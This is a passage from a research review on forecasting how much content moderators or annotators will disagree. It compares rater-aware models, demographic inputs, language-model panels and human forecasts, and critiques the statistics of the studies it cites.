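The finding in *Beyond Demographics* most relevant to forecasting splits is that rater IDs brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the actual one on texts where raters disagreed. The model then did almost as well on these texts as on the others. This did not hold for offensiveness, the task closest to moderation.

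### A smaller role for demographics

Two studies from 2026 suggest that demographics have some value. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how raters judged the same text. Raters from the same group agreed with each other at most 3.1 percentage points more often than raters from different groups. Telling language models about a rater's background hardly changed their accuracy on individual judgements.

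The benefit was clearer when Wang and colleagues combined the predictions for everyone who had rated a text. For models that they prompted without further training, the correlation between the predicted and actual share of raters who found a text offensive rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.54. They attribute this to averaging. If the part of a judgement that demographics can't explain has variance σ², its variance in the average of *n* independent raters is σ²/*n*, or a fifth as much for a panel of five, while any systematic difference between groups remains.

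Some of the improvement had little to do with the particular rater. Wang and colleagues also asked the models what share of people in general would find each text offensive. Without a rater's profile, the models put the share below 10% for 37% of the texts, when it was actually that low for only 17%. With a profile, they put it below 10% for about 26%. Describing a specific reader seems to counteract the models' tendency to expect too much agreement, so it could improve even a forecast made without knowing who the raters are.

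Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, studied when demographics help a model with raters it has not seen. They split a hate speech dataset at random 1,400 times, always keeping the test comments and test raters out of the training data. Demographics helped most when the training raters had mostly agreed, the test raters had not, and the two groups had similar profiles. The model can learn stable patterns from training raters who agree, and disagreement among the test raters leaves something for demographics to explain.

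Even then the gains were modest. The AUROC for individual labels rose from 64.7% to 66.0% in one favourable case and didn't change in an unfavourable one. Training such a model only on a team's most contentious comments would make it harder for the model to do well.

### Survey answers and the newcomer's problem

Questions about attitudes and experience may be more useful than questions about demographics, and they are often less intrusive. Fleisig and colleagues used each rater's race, use of social media, and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, and matched the accuracy they got from a full demographic profile. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how people judge harm from AI, experience of online toxicity and frequent social media use were the strongest predictors of higher harm ratings.

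The more closely a question put to raters concerns the comment itself, the better the answer predicts their ratings, but the less it helps with forecasting. *Who and What?* (2026) found only two rater characteristics that were related to toxicity ratings in all three parts of its data: whether the rater was fine with seeing the post, and whether the rater thought it should be removed. A moderator who answers the second question has already made the decision the forecast is meant to predict.

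Raters' past judgements avoid this circularity, and a moderation log already contains them. Language models can use them without a separate output for each rater. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), gave a language model ten of a rater's earlier labels and asked it to predict the next. The team's paper, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, reports that combining these predictions across raters gave competitive forecasts of how the labels would be distributed. The competition's tasks included irony and sarcasm but not moderation.

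New raters are still hard to predict because they have no labeling history. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) excludes anyone with fewer than 20 labels, which a moderation team can't do with its new raters. The team could first ask them to judge some old comments to build that history.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) prompts language models with a few of a person's earlier judgements and compares the results with those from using somebody else's. For judgements of harmlessness, one example made no difference. With eight examples, accuracy was 50.1% using the person's own and 46.0% using another's.

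The difference is real but small. On items where at least two of three raters had agreed, always guessing the person's most common answer was right 50.2% of the time for harmlessness, slightly more often than the prompted models (49.0%). For helpfulness, the models beat this guess by 52.7% to 46.4%. It may therefore take far fewer judgements to learn how strict a new moderator is than to learn which comments that moderator will see differently from the rest of the team.

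## The view that a language model can stand in for the panel

A new rule has no voting history, so nobody can train a model on past decisions about it. A moderation team can still give a language model the rule, the comment and the rest of the thread, and ask it to predict how moderators would vote.

With a language model, the team doesn't need comments with several votes each, which most logs lack, or information about individual moderators. The model's input also includes the rule, so its forecast can change as soon as the wording does. The trained models described so far learned from votes, so if a forum changed "Don't be rude" to "Don't insult other users", they would keep forecasting votes under the old wording until enough new votes arrived. The language model may also have learned how different readers take a word like "Marxist" from the many arguments about insults in its training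 data.

But a prompt that asks about "moderators" doesn't specify which moderators, so the answer describes an undefined panel that may not resemble the forum's team.

### Getting a forecast out of the model

The simplest method is to ask the model what share of raters would say "violation". Another is to ask it for a verdict many times, with some randomness in its output, and count the answers.

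A team can also ask the model for a list of individual votes. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) reports that these lists often miss disagreement. For one tweet, two of five people voted "offensive", but the model listed five votes for "not offensive".

A team can get more varied votes by writing several prompts, each with its own moderation priority, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. It can also give the same prompt to models from different companies. In both cases, the team uses the split among the outputs as its forecast of human disagreement.

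Villate-Castillo and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a trained classifier, but the method can also start from a language model's probabilities. A team runs the model on old comments with known verdicts and scores each one, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct verdict. Suppose 90% of these scores are 0.65 or lower. For a new comment, the prediction set then contains every verdict that would score 0.65 or lower. If the model puts the probability of removal at 60%, removal scores 0.4 and keeping scores 0.6, so the set contains both verdicts and the comment goes to a human. At 80%, the scores are 0.2 and 0.8, so the set contains only removal.

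The resulting 90% guarantee covers the majority verdict but not how the raters split, since a model can be rightly confident about the majority's decision even when 40% of raters would dissent. The method also needs past verdicts under the same rule, so it can't be used for a new rule.

### Asking for the share of raters

Ni and colleagues compared stated shares with repeated sampling. They tested 60 set-ups, which varied in model size (from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the kind of reasoning used, and whether the model was given worked examples. The five datasets covered hate speech on Gab, three kinds of emotion in Reddit posts, and people's preferences between chatbot answers. The prompts included the original labelling guidelines and told the models to consider why raters might disagree.

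In 95% of 120 matched comparisons, the models' stated vote shares tracked the actual variance of the votes more closely than counts of ten sampled answers did. For one 32-billion-parameter model on hate speech, the correlation was 0.46 with stated shares and 0.14 with sampling.

The wording of the question probably explains much of this. For each sample, Ni and colleagues asked for the label that most raters would choose. A model that correctly predicts that 70% of raters will vote for removal should therefore answer "removal" all ten times, which gives a disagreement score of zero. Sampling might do better if each prompt asked for the vote of one randomly chosen rater. With the original prompt, sampling predicted the majority's verdict better than the model's stated shares did.

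The table below shows the correlation between forecast and actual variance on random samples of 1,000 items. The first column averages the results of five models that reasoned in writing before stating a share. The second shows the best result from any model that stated a share. The third shows the result for DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Ni and colleagues trained on human votes.

| Dataset | Average language model | Best language model | DeBERTa |
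|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Positive emotion | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Negative emotion | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Chatbot preferences | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

DeBERTa had 2,000 training items each for hate speech and emotions, and 1,250 for chatbot preferences, all with at least four votes per item. A team with that many votes would do better to train a small model for most of these tasks. For a team without them, a correlation of about 0.36 on hate speech is useful because the forecast requires no votes. The second column overstates what a team would get, because it reports the best of 30 combinations of model and prompt, chosen after seeing the test results.

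Larger models generally did somewhat better, but on hate speech, without examples or written reasoning, the 671-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.29, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter model (0.28). Adding five example posts, each with the share of raters who had called it hateful, improved the hate speech correlation in 80% of comparisons, but similar examples usually made forecasts of chatbot preferences worse.

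These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the absolute figures may understate what current models can do.

### Does reasoning help?

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks an ordinary chat model to reason in writing before answering, made the model's stated shares more accurate in 72% of comparisons on the random samples. Ni and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. These models beat their chat counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on items where raters were closely divided. Making them reason for longer rarely helped.

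In a manual check of the cases where two DeepSeek models differed most, the reasoning model tended to assume that all raters would apply the guidelines the same way. For example, one post mocked "the left" over a Supreme Court retirement. The reasoning model did not treat the left as a protected group, while the chat model allowed that left-wing readers might find the post offensive.

The chat model's wider forecasts were not always more accurate. Capital letters and exclamation marks raised the chat models' scores. None of the raters saw hate speech in a post reading "DEFEND EUROPA", but one chat model predicted that 60% would, and its reasoning counterpart predicted 30%.

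The test on closely divided items exaggerates the weakness of reasoning models, because any model that predicts more disagreement scores better on it, even if the model can't identify which items are contentious. The minority share in this test was always between a third and a half, so a constant forecast of 50% would be off by at most 0.17. On the hate speech posts, all three kinds of model had average errors between 0.20 and 0.24, worse than the constant forecast.

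A moderation team doesn't know in advance which comments are divisive, so the random samples are closer to its situation. On the random sample of hate speech, the average correlation was 0.37 for reasoning models and 0.36 for chat models, with or without written reasoning. With five examples, the averages were 0.42 for reasoning models and 0.38 for chat models. For hate speech at least, the evidence doesn't support avoiding reasoning models.

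Reinforcement learning can also reward accurate forecasts of disagreement. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) had a model give a verdict and a confidence level, and treated the confidence as a forecast of the share of raters who would agree. Part of the reward was 1 minus the gap between the forecast and the actual share. If three of five raters call a tweet offensive, a verdict of "offensive" with 90% confidence earns 0.7 from this part of the reward, and the same verdict with 60% confidence earns 1.

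Lu and colleagues report that their full training method made the model's confidence better reflect human disagreement on offensiveness, sarcasm and sentiment without making its verdicts less accurate. This suggests that the problem with reasoning models comes from what their training rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But for offensiveness, the method needed 6,592 training tweets with five votes each, so it loses the main advantage of using a language model, which is not having to collect many human votes.

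### Five prompts with different priorities

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, built a panel from one small model, GPT-5.4-Nano. They created five "agents" by prompting it separately to focus on harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each agent produced a decision to keep or remove a post, with written reasons.

The method then sorts posts by whether at least four of the five verdicts match and by how similar the five sets of reasons are on average. To measure similarity, it converts each set of reasons into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. The table shows the result for 1,000 posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Human disagreement is the standard deviation of the raters' scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

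| Agents' verdicts | Agents' reasons | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four match | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| At least four match | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Split 3–2 | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Split 3–2 | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak counted the quarter of posts with the most human disagreement as contentious. The four-way sorting predicted these posts with an AUROC of 0.72. Vote entropy, which measures only how evenly the five verdicts split, reached 0.66, and the dissimilarity of the reasons alone reached 0.68. A single agent's stated confidence reached 0.61.

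A model trained on human disagreement did only slightly better, at 0.73, but it was a weak benchmark. It was trained on 200 posts, and its inputs were summary figures about the agents' outputs, not the posts themselves. Zhang and Çöltekin trained better benchmark models on the text of about 3,000 items from the same corpus. Those models' forecasts had a rank correlation with human disagreement of 0.42 to 0.45, and the five agents reached 0.44. The two studies tested different samples, but the agents seem to have roughly matched a small trained model.

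Wawer and Chudziak still used some human votes: they took 200 further posts with several ratings each to decide how similar the reasons had to be to count as "similar". The corpus is also older than the models, so its ratings may have been in their training data.

Most of the information for predicting human disagreement comes from the agents' verdicts. Average human disagreement was 0.38 when at least four agents agreed and 0.74 when they split 3–2. But they split 3–2 on 762 of the 1,000 posts. Vote entropy is the same for all 762, and sending them all to human moderators would save the moderators little work. Comparing the agents' reasons separates some of these posts from the rest.

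### What similar reasons mean

Wawer and Chudziak suggest that when agents give similar reasons but reach different verdicts, their disagreement reflects a conflict of values. In their example, a post accuses "these people" of "destroying everything we built". The agents identified the same features, but those focused on harm and community norms voted to remove the post, while those focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it. Human raters were also sharply divided, though Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that the raters may simply not have known who "these people" were.

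The other half of the interpretation fits the results badly. If agents reach the same verdict for similar reasons, the post should be an easy case, and the paper recommends such posts as candidates for automatic decisions. Yet human raters disagreed more on these posts (0.59 on average) than on posts where the agents reached the same verdict for different reasons (0.34). A platform that followed the recommendation would automate decisions on the more contentious posts. The same-reasons group had only 41 posts, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is the opposite of what the theory implies.

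Human raters disagreed more when the agents gave similar reasons, whether or not the agents' verdicts matched. Across all 1,000 posts, human disagreement averaged 0.76 when the reasons were similar and 0.64 when they were different. Perhaps the agents write similar reasons when a post raises one obvious issue, even if people disagree about that issue. But the baseline that predicts *more* disagreement when reasons are less similar correlated positively (0.38) with human disagreement, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. Sorting posts by whether the agents' verdicts and reasons match may still help predict disagreement, but it is poor evidence about why people disagree.

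Giving the five agents different priorities raised the F1 score for finding contentious posts to 0.59, from 0.50 when they all shared one prompt. The shared-prompt score was slightly below the score from using the dissimilarity of the reasons alone. Dropping the harm-focused agent lowered the score from 0.59 to 0.53, while adding two more perspectives raised it only to 0.60. Replacing GPT-5.4-Nano with Claude 4.5 Sonnet or MiniMax M3 made little difference (0.57 and 0.58).

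Changing the model within a panel may add more variety than changing the prompt. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) compared labels from several models, each prompted to imitate different experts. Labels from one model imitating different experts agreed at a kappa of about 0.68 to 0.90, while labels from different models imitating the same expert agreed at only 0.48 to 0.64. Wawer and Chudziak did not test a panel of mixed models.

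### Disagreement between different models

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared language models with human annotators on political texts. The researchers took one yes/no classification task, such as whether a passage concerns taxes or gun control, from each of 14 published studies and sampled 100 texts per task. Thirteen models and the three doctoral students who wrote the paper applied the same written rules. The students did not discuss difficult cases.

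The models disagreed much more on texts that divided the students. In the seven tasks where the students agreed most, the models' disagreement score averaged 0.075 on texts where the students were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. In the other seven tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

People also disagreed more about the texts that divided the models. For two of the tasks, five specialists judged the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Pairs of specialists agreed 93% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Among 165 crowdworkers, who covered all 14 tasks, the disagreement score was 0.24 for the texts on which the models agreed most and 0.38 for those on which they agreed least.

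The models' disagreement therefore helps show where people split, but it understates how much. The models' average disagreement score was 0.25 on texts that had split the students 2–1. Two dissenters among 13 models would give a score of 0.26, so the models still mostly agreed on those texts. Some of this gap is expected, because three people can easily split 2–1 by chance. Xu and Jurgens nevertheless describe the compression of human disagreement as a general problem with language models' judgements.

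A team with only one model could run it repeatedly, but whether that works depends on the model. Over ten runs, GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41% of the texts that divided the students and 11% of the others. For Qwen2.5-7B, both figures were about 2%. Rewording the prompt was more dependable. Across 64 versions of the prompt, six of seven models gave more varied answers on the texts that divided the students than on the others.

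The researchers also tested a revised rule for a task on international crises, with clearer definitions and added guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The disagreement score among crowdworkers fell from 0.42 to 0.29. Most of the recent models also moved closer to the students' labels, although two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

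This is the best evidence that a language model's ability to read the rule is useful. A forum could try two drafts of a rule on several capable models and see which draft produces less disagreement. But the study is a favourable test for the models, because the students had similar training and many of the hard cases were hard because a definition was unclear. Moderators who understand a rule may still disagree about whether "Marxist" is hostile, and these tasks provide little evidence about whether models would too.

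### Whose judgements the model reproduces

If a model reflects some people's judgements better than others', its simulated panel will leave out some of the real panel's views. Lai and colleagues tried to measure this with four small models (1 billion to 8 billion parameters) and four datasets of scaled ratings for violence, hate speech, offensiveness or unacceptability.

They used the non-conformity score from conformal prediction to measure how badly a model's probabilities fit one rater's grade. For a scale with *K* grades and a rater who chose grade *y*, the score is

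[(1 − *p*(*y*))² + the sum of *p*(*y*′)² over all other grades *y*′] / *K*.

Suppose a model gives grade 3 a probability of 0.7 and grade 4 a probability of 0.3 on a five-grade scale. If the rater chose 3, the score is (0.09 + 0.09)/5 = 0.036. If the rater chose 0, the score is (1 + 0.49 + 0.09)/5 = 0.316. If the model had spread its probability evenly over all five grades, the score would be 0.16 whichever grade the rater chose. The formula therefore penalises a confident mismatch more than an uncertain one.

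Lai and colleagues use the term "ghost prediction" for a grade that a model predicts but none of the human raters chose. Larger models were more confident than smaller ones in their ghost predictions, so a model's confidence doesn't guarantee that even one person would agree with it.

A ghost prediction is not necessarily a mistake, however. The offensiveness dataset had about 32 raters per comment, who together used 92% of the available grades on average, while the violence dataset had about six, who used 35%. The offensiveness dataset had the fewest ghost predictions, probably largely because its panels were so big. With a few more raters per comment, someone in the other datasets might also have chosen the model's grade.

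Lai and colleagues examined which raters a model resembled, using a summary they called the "Ghost Annotator": the three quartiles of the non-conformity scores of the model's ghost predictions. They summarised each human rater in the offensiveness dataset in the same way, then calculated the share of each demographic group that fell among the quarter of raters most similar to the model. With no bias, that share would be about 25% for every group. When the model's summary came from the other three datasets, the share was 21% to 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and 28% to 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

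Lai and colleagues attribute the pattern to biases in the text on which all four models were trained, because the results were nearly identical across models. But three numbers are a very coarse summary of how someone judges, and that alone could make different models look alike. In the more direct comparison, where the models and the raters had judged the same comments, the figure for the young African men ranged from 13% to 27% depending on the model. Only two of the four models still resembled these men least of all the groups.

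Standard tests of whether a model can replace human raters may miss such a bias. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated a task in which a larger and a smaller group of raters held different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed the test, although a panel of such models would never show the split between the groups. A model that answered at random could also pass when agreement among human raters was below 0.1, and the paper recommends using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A team with a very subjective rule may therefore have to collect several human votes on a sample of comments and compare the splits directly.

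## Rater-blind, rater-aware and human forecasts compared

A moderator knows things that none of these models receive. She may remember how the team settled an earlier argument over "Marxist" and which colleague removes almost every personal remark. Her own hesitation over a comment is also a clue that raters will disagree. She already has to read the comment to vote on it, so adding a forecast takes only a few extra seconds.

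This assumes that moderators see enough of each other's decisions to learn their teammates' habits. A moderator of r/ChangeMyView told Koshy and colleagues that when one team member makes a decision, the others very rarely know about it.

### Predicting what other people would say

In vicarious annotation, raters label an item themselves and also predict how other people would label it. The answers can serve as a forecast of disagreement. A Democrat who finds a comment harmless but expects Republicans to find it offensive is forecasting a split between the two parties.

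In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues (2023) asked raters whether YouTube comments about US politics offended them and how people with different political beliefs would take the comments. The results suggest that on sensitive issues, raters' political leanings affect both what offends them and what they expect to offend others. A forecast built from such predictions may therefore depend on the raters' politics.

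A rater can understand the other side and still predict its view wrongly. Republicans disagree with each other too, and nobody can reliably predict the view of a group that doesn't share one. A fair benchmark would be how much the group's members agree with each other.

Predicting a group's verdict is also harder than predicting a split. Someone may correctly predict that Democrats and Republicans will disagree about a comment on guns, but get both vicarious labels wrong because she is mistaken about which party will object. Koshy and colleagues avoided this problem by asking raters about the split itself, and compared their answers with a model's forecasts for the same comments.

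### How Venire's model makes a forecast

Venire's model is built around BERT, a small language model from 2018. Each rater has a special token, like an extra word in BERT's vocabulary, that goes in front of the comment. BERT turns every token into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list in response to the others over a series of layers. The final numbers for the rater's token therefore reflect both the rater and the comment. A small network then turns them into the probability that this rater would vote "violation", and a probability above 0.5 counts as a predicted "violation" vote.

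Davani and colleagues' model uses one shared representation of the text for all raters and separates them only in the final layer. In the model with a rater token, the token interacts with the words throughout the network, so the model could in principle learn that one moderator objects to sarcasm and another to political labels.

The disagreement score comes from the predicted votes of 100 sampled raters (rater-blind) or of the actual panel (rater-aware). To get a yes/no forecast, Koshy and colleagues assume the predicted votes are correct and flag a comment when a low-consensus vote is more likely than a high-consensus one.

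It is easy to work out what this rule means for a panel of five. If a share *p* of raters would vote "violation", the panel splits 3–2 in one direction or the other with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*²(1 − *p*)³ = 10*p*²(1 − *p*)².

This exceeds one half when *p* is between about 0.34 and 0.66, so the rater-blind forecast flags a comment when roughly 34 to 66 of the 100 predicted votes are for removal. The rater-aware forecast flags it when the five predicted votes split 3–2.

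### Toxicity ratings

Koshy and colleagues first tested the model on the toxicity dataset used by Gordon and colleagues and by Fleisig and colleagues. It contains 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each with five ratings. They counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or worse as a vote for "toxic", trained the model on 75% of the comments and tested it on 15% (about 16,100 comments).

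The rater-aware forecast, made with the names of all five raters, did better than the rater-blind forecast. AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.74 and accuracy from 70.0% to 73.4%. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Precision rose from 0.55 to 0.64, while recall rose only from 0.43 to 0.45, so the model still missed more than half of the low-consensus comments.

### A written rule, with forecasts from people

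Toxicity ratings differ from moderation decisions in three ways. Few forums have as many past decisions as the toxicity dataset has ratings, moderation logs rarely contain several votes on the same comment, and the survey behind the dataset did not clearly define "toxic". Koshy and colleagues therefore paid 34 crowdworkers to apply Rule 2 of r/ChangeMyView, which bans rudeness and hostility, to comments from the forum's moderation log. The crowdworkers were US residents, native English speakers and Reddit users.

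The raters began with a short version of the guidelines and three practice comments, and learned what the forum's moderators had decided about each comment. They then labelled 3,280 training comments, with one person judging each, as in a typical log. Koshy and colleagues planned to collect seven votes on each of the 200 test comments but got ten because of a software fault. The model received each comment and the start of the comment or post it replied to.

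Crowdworkers also made their forecasts on the test comments. After voting on a comment, each crowdworker read that six other people would judge it too, then predicted either "high consensus" (a 6–0 or 5–1 vote) or "low consensus" (4–2 or 3–3). Each correct forecast earned a 10-cent bonus, up to $2 for a block of 20 comments.

To score the forecasts, Koshy and colleagues picked one person's forecast for each comment and compared it with the votes of six of the others. They repeated this 100 times with new random choices and averaged the results. They scored the model against the votes in the same way. The table gives the results of both experiments.

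| Task | Forecast | AUROC | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rater-blind | 0.69 | 70.0% | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Toxicity | Rater-aware | 0.74 | 73.4% | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Rule 2 | Rater-blind | 0.63 | 61.5% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Rule 2 | Rater-aware | 0.62 | 60.3% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Rule 2 | Human | none | 62.1% | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The human forecasts have no AUROC because people answered only "high" or "low", which doesn't rank the comments.

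All three forecasts for Rule 2 performed about equally poorly, since a forecaster who never flagged a comment as low-consensus would have been about as accurate. The reported scores imply that about 78 of the 200 comments were low-consensus. The rater-blind model flagged about 70 comments, 36 of them correctly, and a typical person flagged about 60, 31 of them correctly.

The model was much better at predicting the majority's verdict, with an AUROC of 0.85 on Rule 2. It could often predict which way a panel would lean, but had trouble predicting whether one or two of the six raters would dissent.

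### What the human forecasts tested

The crowdworkers didn't know each other, had no history of shared decisions, and had no way to learn that a particular colleague was strict. The experiment therefore tested whether someone who has just read the guidelines can recognise a contentious comment. The main reason for asking moderators is that they may know their team, and the experiment didn't test whether that knowledge helps.

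The bonus also discouraged people from predicting low-consensus votes. Someone who saw a 40% chance of a low-consensus vote would earn most, on average, by answering "high consensus", and so would someone who saw a 5% chance. This may be one reason the human forecasts had the lowest recall. Asking for a probability, and paying more the closer it came to the outcome, would have distinguished these two forecasts and made it possible to calculate an AUROC.

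Each human forecast came from one person, while the rater-blind model combined 100 predicted votes. Since several people judged every test comment, Koshy and colleagues could have ranked the comments by how many people expected low consensus. That ranking would probably have been better than one person's guess, although a team that can have ten people read every comment can measure their disagreement directly instead of forecasting it.

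### Which differences are larger than sampling error

With a different set of test comments, all these figures would have come out slightly differently. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For an accuracy *a* on *n* comments, it is

√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*).

This gives about 0.35 percentage points for each forecast on toxicity, which has about 16,100 test comments, and about 3.4 points on Rule 2, which has 200.

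The toxicity gap between the rater-blind and rater-aware forecasts is 3.3 points, more than six times the standard error of about 0.5 points it would have if the two forecasts' errors were unrelated. The errors are probably related, because both forecasts come from the same model and cover the same comments, so the actual standard error is probably smaller.

For Rule 2, the gap is 1.3 points in the opposite direction, or two or three comments out of 200. The human forecasts beat the rater-blind model by 0.6 points, or about one comment. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. The AUROCs support the same conclusion. For toxicity, the gap is 0.04 and the AUROCs have standard errors of about 0.005, using a standard approximation. For Rule 2, the gap is 0.01 and the standard errors are about 0.04.

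The Rule 2 experiment is also too small to show that knowing the panel doesn't help. If the two forecasts differed on a fifth of the comments, the standard error of the gap in accuracy would be about 3.2 points, and the result would be compatible with a true advantage of 3.3 points for the rater-aware forecast, the same as for toxicity. Under the same assumption, an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of that size would require about 1,400 comments. Likewise, Koshy and colleagues say that the model forecast disagreement about as accurately as a person, but the true difference could be several points either way.

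These standard errors cover only the choice of comments. Another group of 34 crowdworkers could have produced different results as well.

### Why knowing the panel may have helped less

If the advantage really is smaller for Rule 2, a shortage of training data is an obvious possible cause. The toxicity model learned from about 400,000 ratings and the Rule 2 model from 3,280. Although the Rule 2 model had more data about each person, it had too few examples to learn what rude comments look like. Nearly all the Rule 2 raters supplied about 100 ratings each, while the toxicity raters supplied an average of about 31, of which about 23 would have been in the training data.

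That shortage made its predictions of individual votes less accurate (73%, compared with 82% for toxicity), and the rater-aware forecast is especially sensitive to such errors because it relies on so few predictions. If six raters all voted the same way, and each predicted vote had a 27% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the predicted votes would split 4–2 or 3–3 about half the time, wrongly forecasting disagreement. With five raters and an 18% chance of error, as for toxicity, such false alarms would occur about 22% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because unanimous comments are usually easier to predict than others. The rater-blind forecast is less sensitive to errors. If they were equally common on every comment, they would push the shares among its 100 predicted votes towards 50% but mostly leave the comments in the same order.

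Rounding each prediction to a yes or no makes this worse. Six rounded votes allow only four levels of disagreement (6–0, 5–1, 4–2 and 3–3), compared with 51 for a hundred votes, so the model can't rank the many comments that tie. Keeping the probabilities, as in the calculation for the two "Marxist" panels, would give the rater-aware forecast finer distinctions without new data.

Having only one label per comment may also matter. The toxicity model saw each training comment with five different rater tokens, often with different labels. Since the text was the same, only the token could account for the difference. For Rule 2, the model had to compare votes on different comments to distinguish strict raters from rude comments. This was possible because Koshy and colleagues assigned the comments at random, but the model would need more data to reach the same accuracy.

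The guidelines may also have made it less useful to know who the raters were. They say that insults aimed at public figures are allowed, that calling an argument "moronic" probably isn't, and that a single hostile sentence in a long comment is enough for removal. Two people who would draw these lines differently if asked about "toxicity" may draw them in the same place after reading the guidelines. The remaining disagreements would then come mostly from borderline comments, on which any rater might vote either way.

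Koshy and colleagues note that they did not separate the effect of single labels from the other differences between their experiments. A researcher could use the toxicity dataset to answer part of this question without collecting new votes, by training one copy of the model on all the training comments with one rating each and another on a fifth of the comments with all five ratings. Both copies would have the same total number of ratings and about the same number per rater. If the rater-aware advantage were larger in the second copy, repeated votes would be worth having even if the model trained on fewer comments. A moderation team faces this trade-off when it decides whether to pay for second votes. Training more copies on progressively smaller samples would show the effect of the amount of data. With 16,100 test comments, even an advantage of one or two points would be detectable.

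Testing the effect of the rule would require new data. Researchers could randomly split raters into two groups and show both the same comments. One group would judge toxicity without a definition, and the other would apply Rule 2 with its guidelines. If knowing who the raters were improved forecasts only for the toxicity group, the rule would explain the difference.

### Describing the panel by its demographics

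A model can also use a description of the panel's members. Wan and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa to predict disagreement directly, measured as the share of raters outside the majority. Two of their five datasets included the raters' demographics. In one of those two, three people judged whether a social media post could offend anyone.

People can disagree even about how much disagreement to expect. The other dataset contains vicarious judgements, in which five people estimated how many others would agree with a statement about social norms, on a scale from almost nobody to everybody. For the statement "It's okay to have abortion", three answered that it was controversial, one that people occasionally think this, and one that it was a common belief.

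Wan and colleagues gave the model the raters' demographics in two ways. In the group version, the model received the text with a description of everyone who had judged it. In the personal version, it received a separate copy of the text for each rater, with only that rater's description attached, but still had to predict the whole panel's disagreement.

| Input | Offensiveness: F1 | Offensiveness: squared error | Social norms: F1 | Social norms: squared error |
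|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 66.0 | 0.086 | 52.3 | 0.056 |
| Text and the whole group | 65.4 | 0.086 | 14.6 | 0.065 |
| Text and one person | 85.6 | 0.033 | 48.8 | 0.009 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that demographics help to predict disagreement. But the group version, which describes every rater on a panel, did no better than the text alone on offensiveness and much worse on social norms. It's hard to see why the personal version, which describes only one of those raters, should predict the panel's disagreement better.

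The repetition of the texts may explain the difference. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the personal version may work partly as oversampling, because the model is trained on each text several times. A more serious problem could arise if they split the data into training and test sets after making the copies. The same post could then appear in both sets with the same disagreement score, and the model could score well by memorizing it. The squared error fell further on the dataset with five copies of each text (by 84%) than on the one with three (by 62%), which is consistent with memorization. Repeating the texts without demographics, and keeping all copies of a text in the same set, would help test these explanations. Until someone does this, the group version is the better test of whether a panel's demographics help, and it showed no benefit.

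### Simulating other panels

Wan and colleagues also used their model to ask whether disagreement came from the text or from the people who judged it. They combined four genders, seven ethnic groups and five age ranges into 140 artificial profiles, attached each profile to about 600 texts from each dataset, and measured how much the predicted disagreement varied. They took the text itself to be controversial or uncontroversial if the prediction hardly changed, and attributed the disagreement to the raters if it varied a lot.

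The training method makes small changes in the forecast likely, whatever causes the disagreement. Each copy of a text had a different rater's description but the same disagreement score, so the model learned to give the same answer for different people. This may be why a forecast stays the same across 140 profiles. The simulation also changes only one rater's description at a time, which isn't the same as replacing the panel.

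The social norms dataset includes the statement "It is understandable to want to spend holidays with family." Its original disagreement score was 0.5, but the average prediction across the artificial profiles was only 0.04. Wan and colleagues treat such cases as signs that other raters would have agreed. But the model may have learned only that people rarely disagree about statements like this one, which a text-only model could also have learned. The low forecast is probably sensible, but it gives little information about which people would agree.

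A model like Venire's suits this kind of simulation better because it predicts each person's vote separately, so a team can swap one panel member for another.

### Individual and pooled models in competition

The Learning with Disagreements competitions provide a broader comparison because teams can use any method to predict how the votes on each item will split. Some train a single model on the pooled votes, while others predict each rater's label and then combine the predictions.

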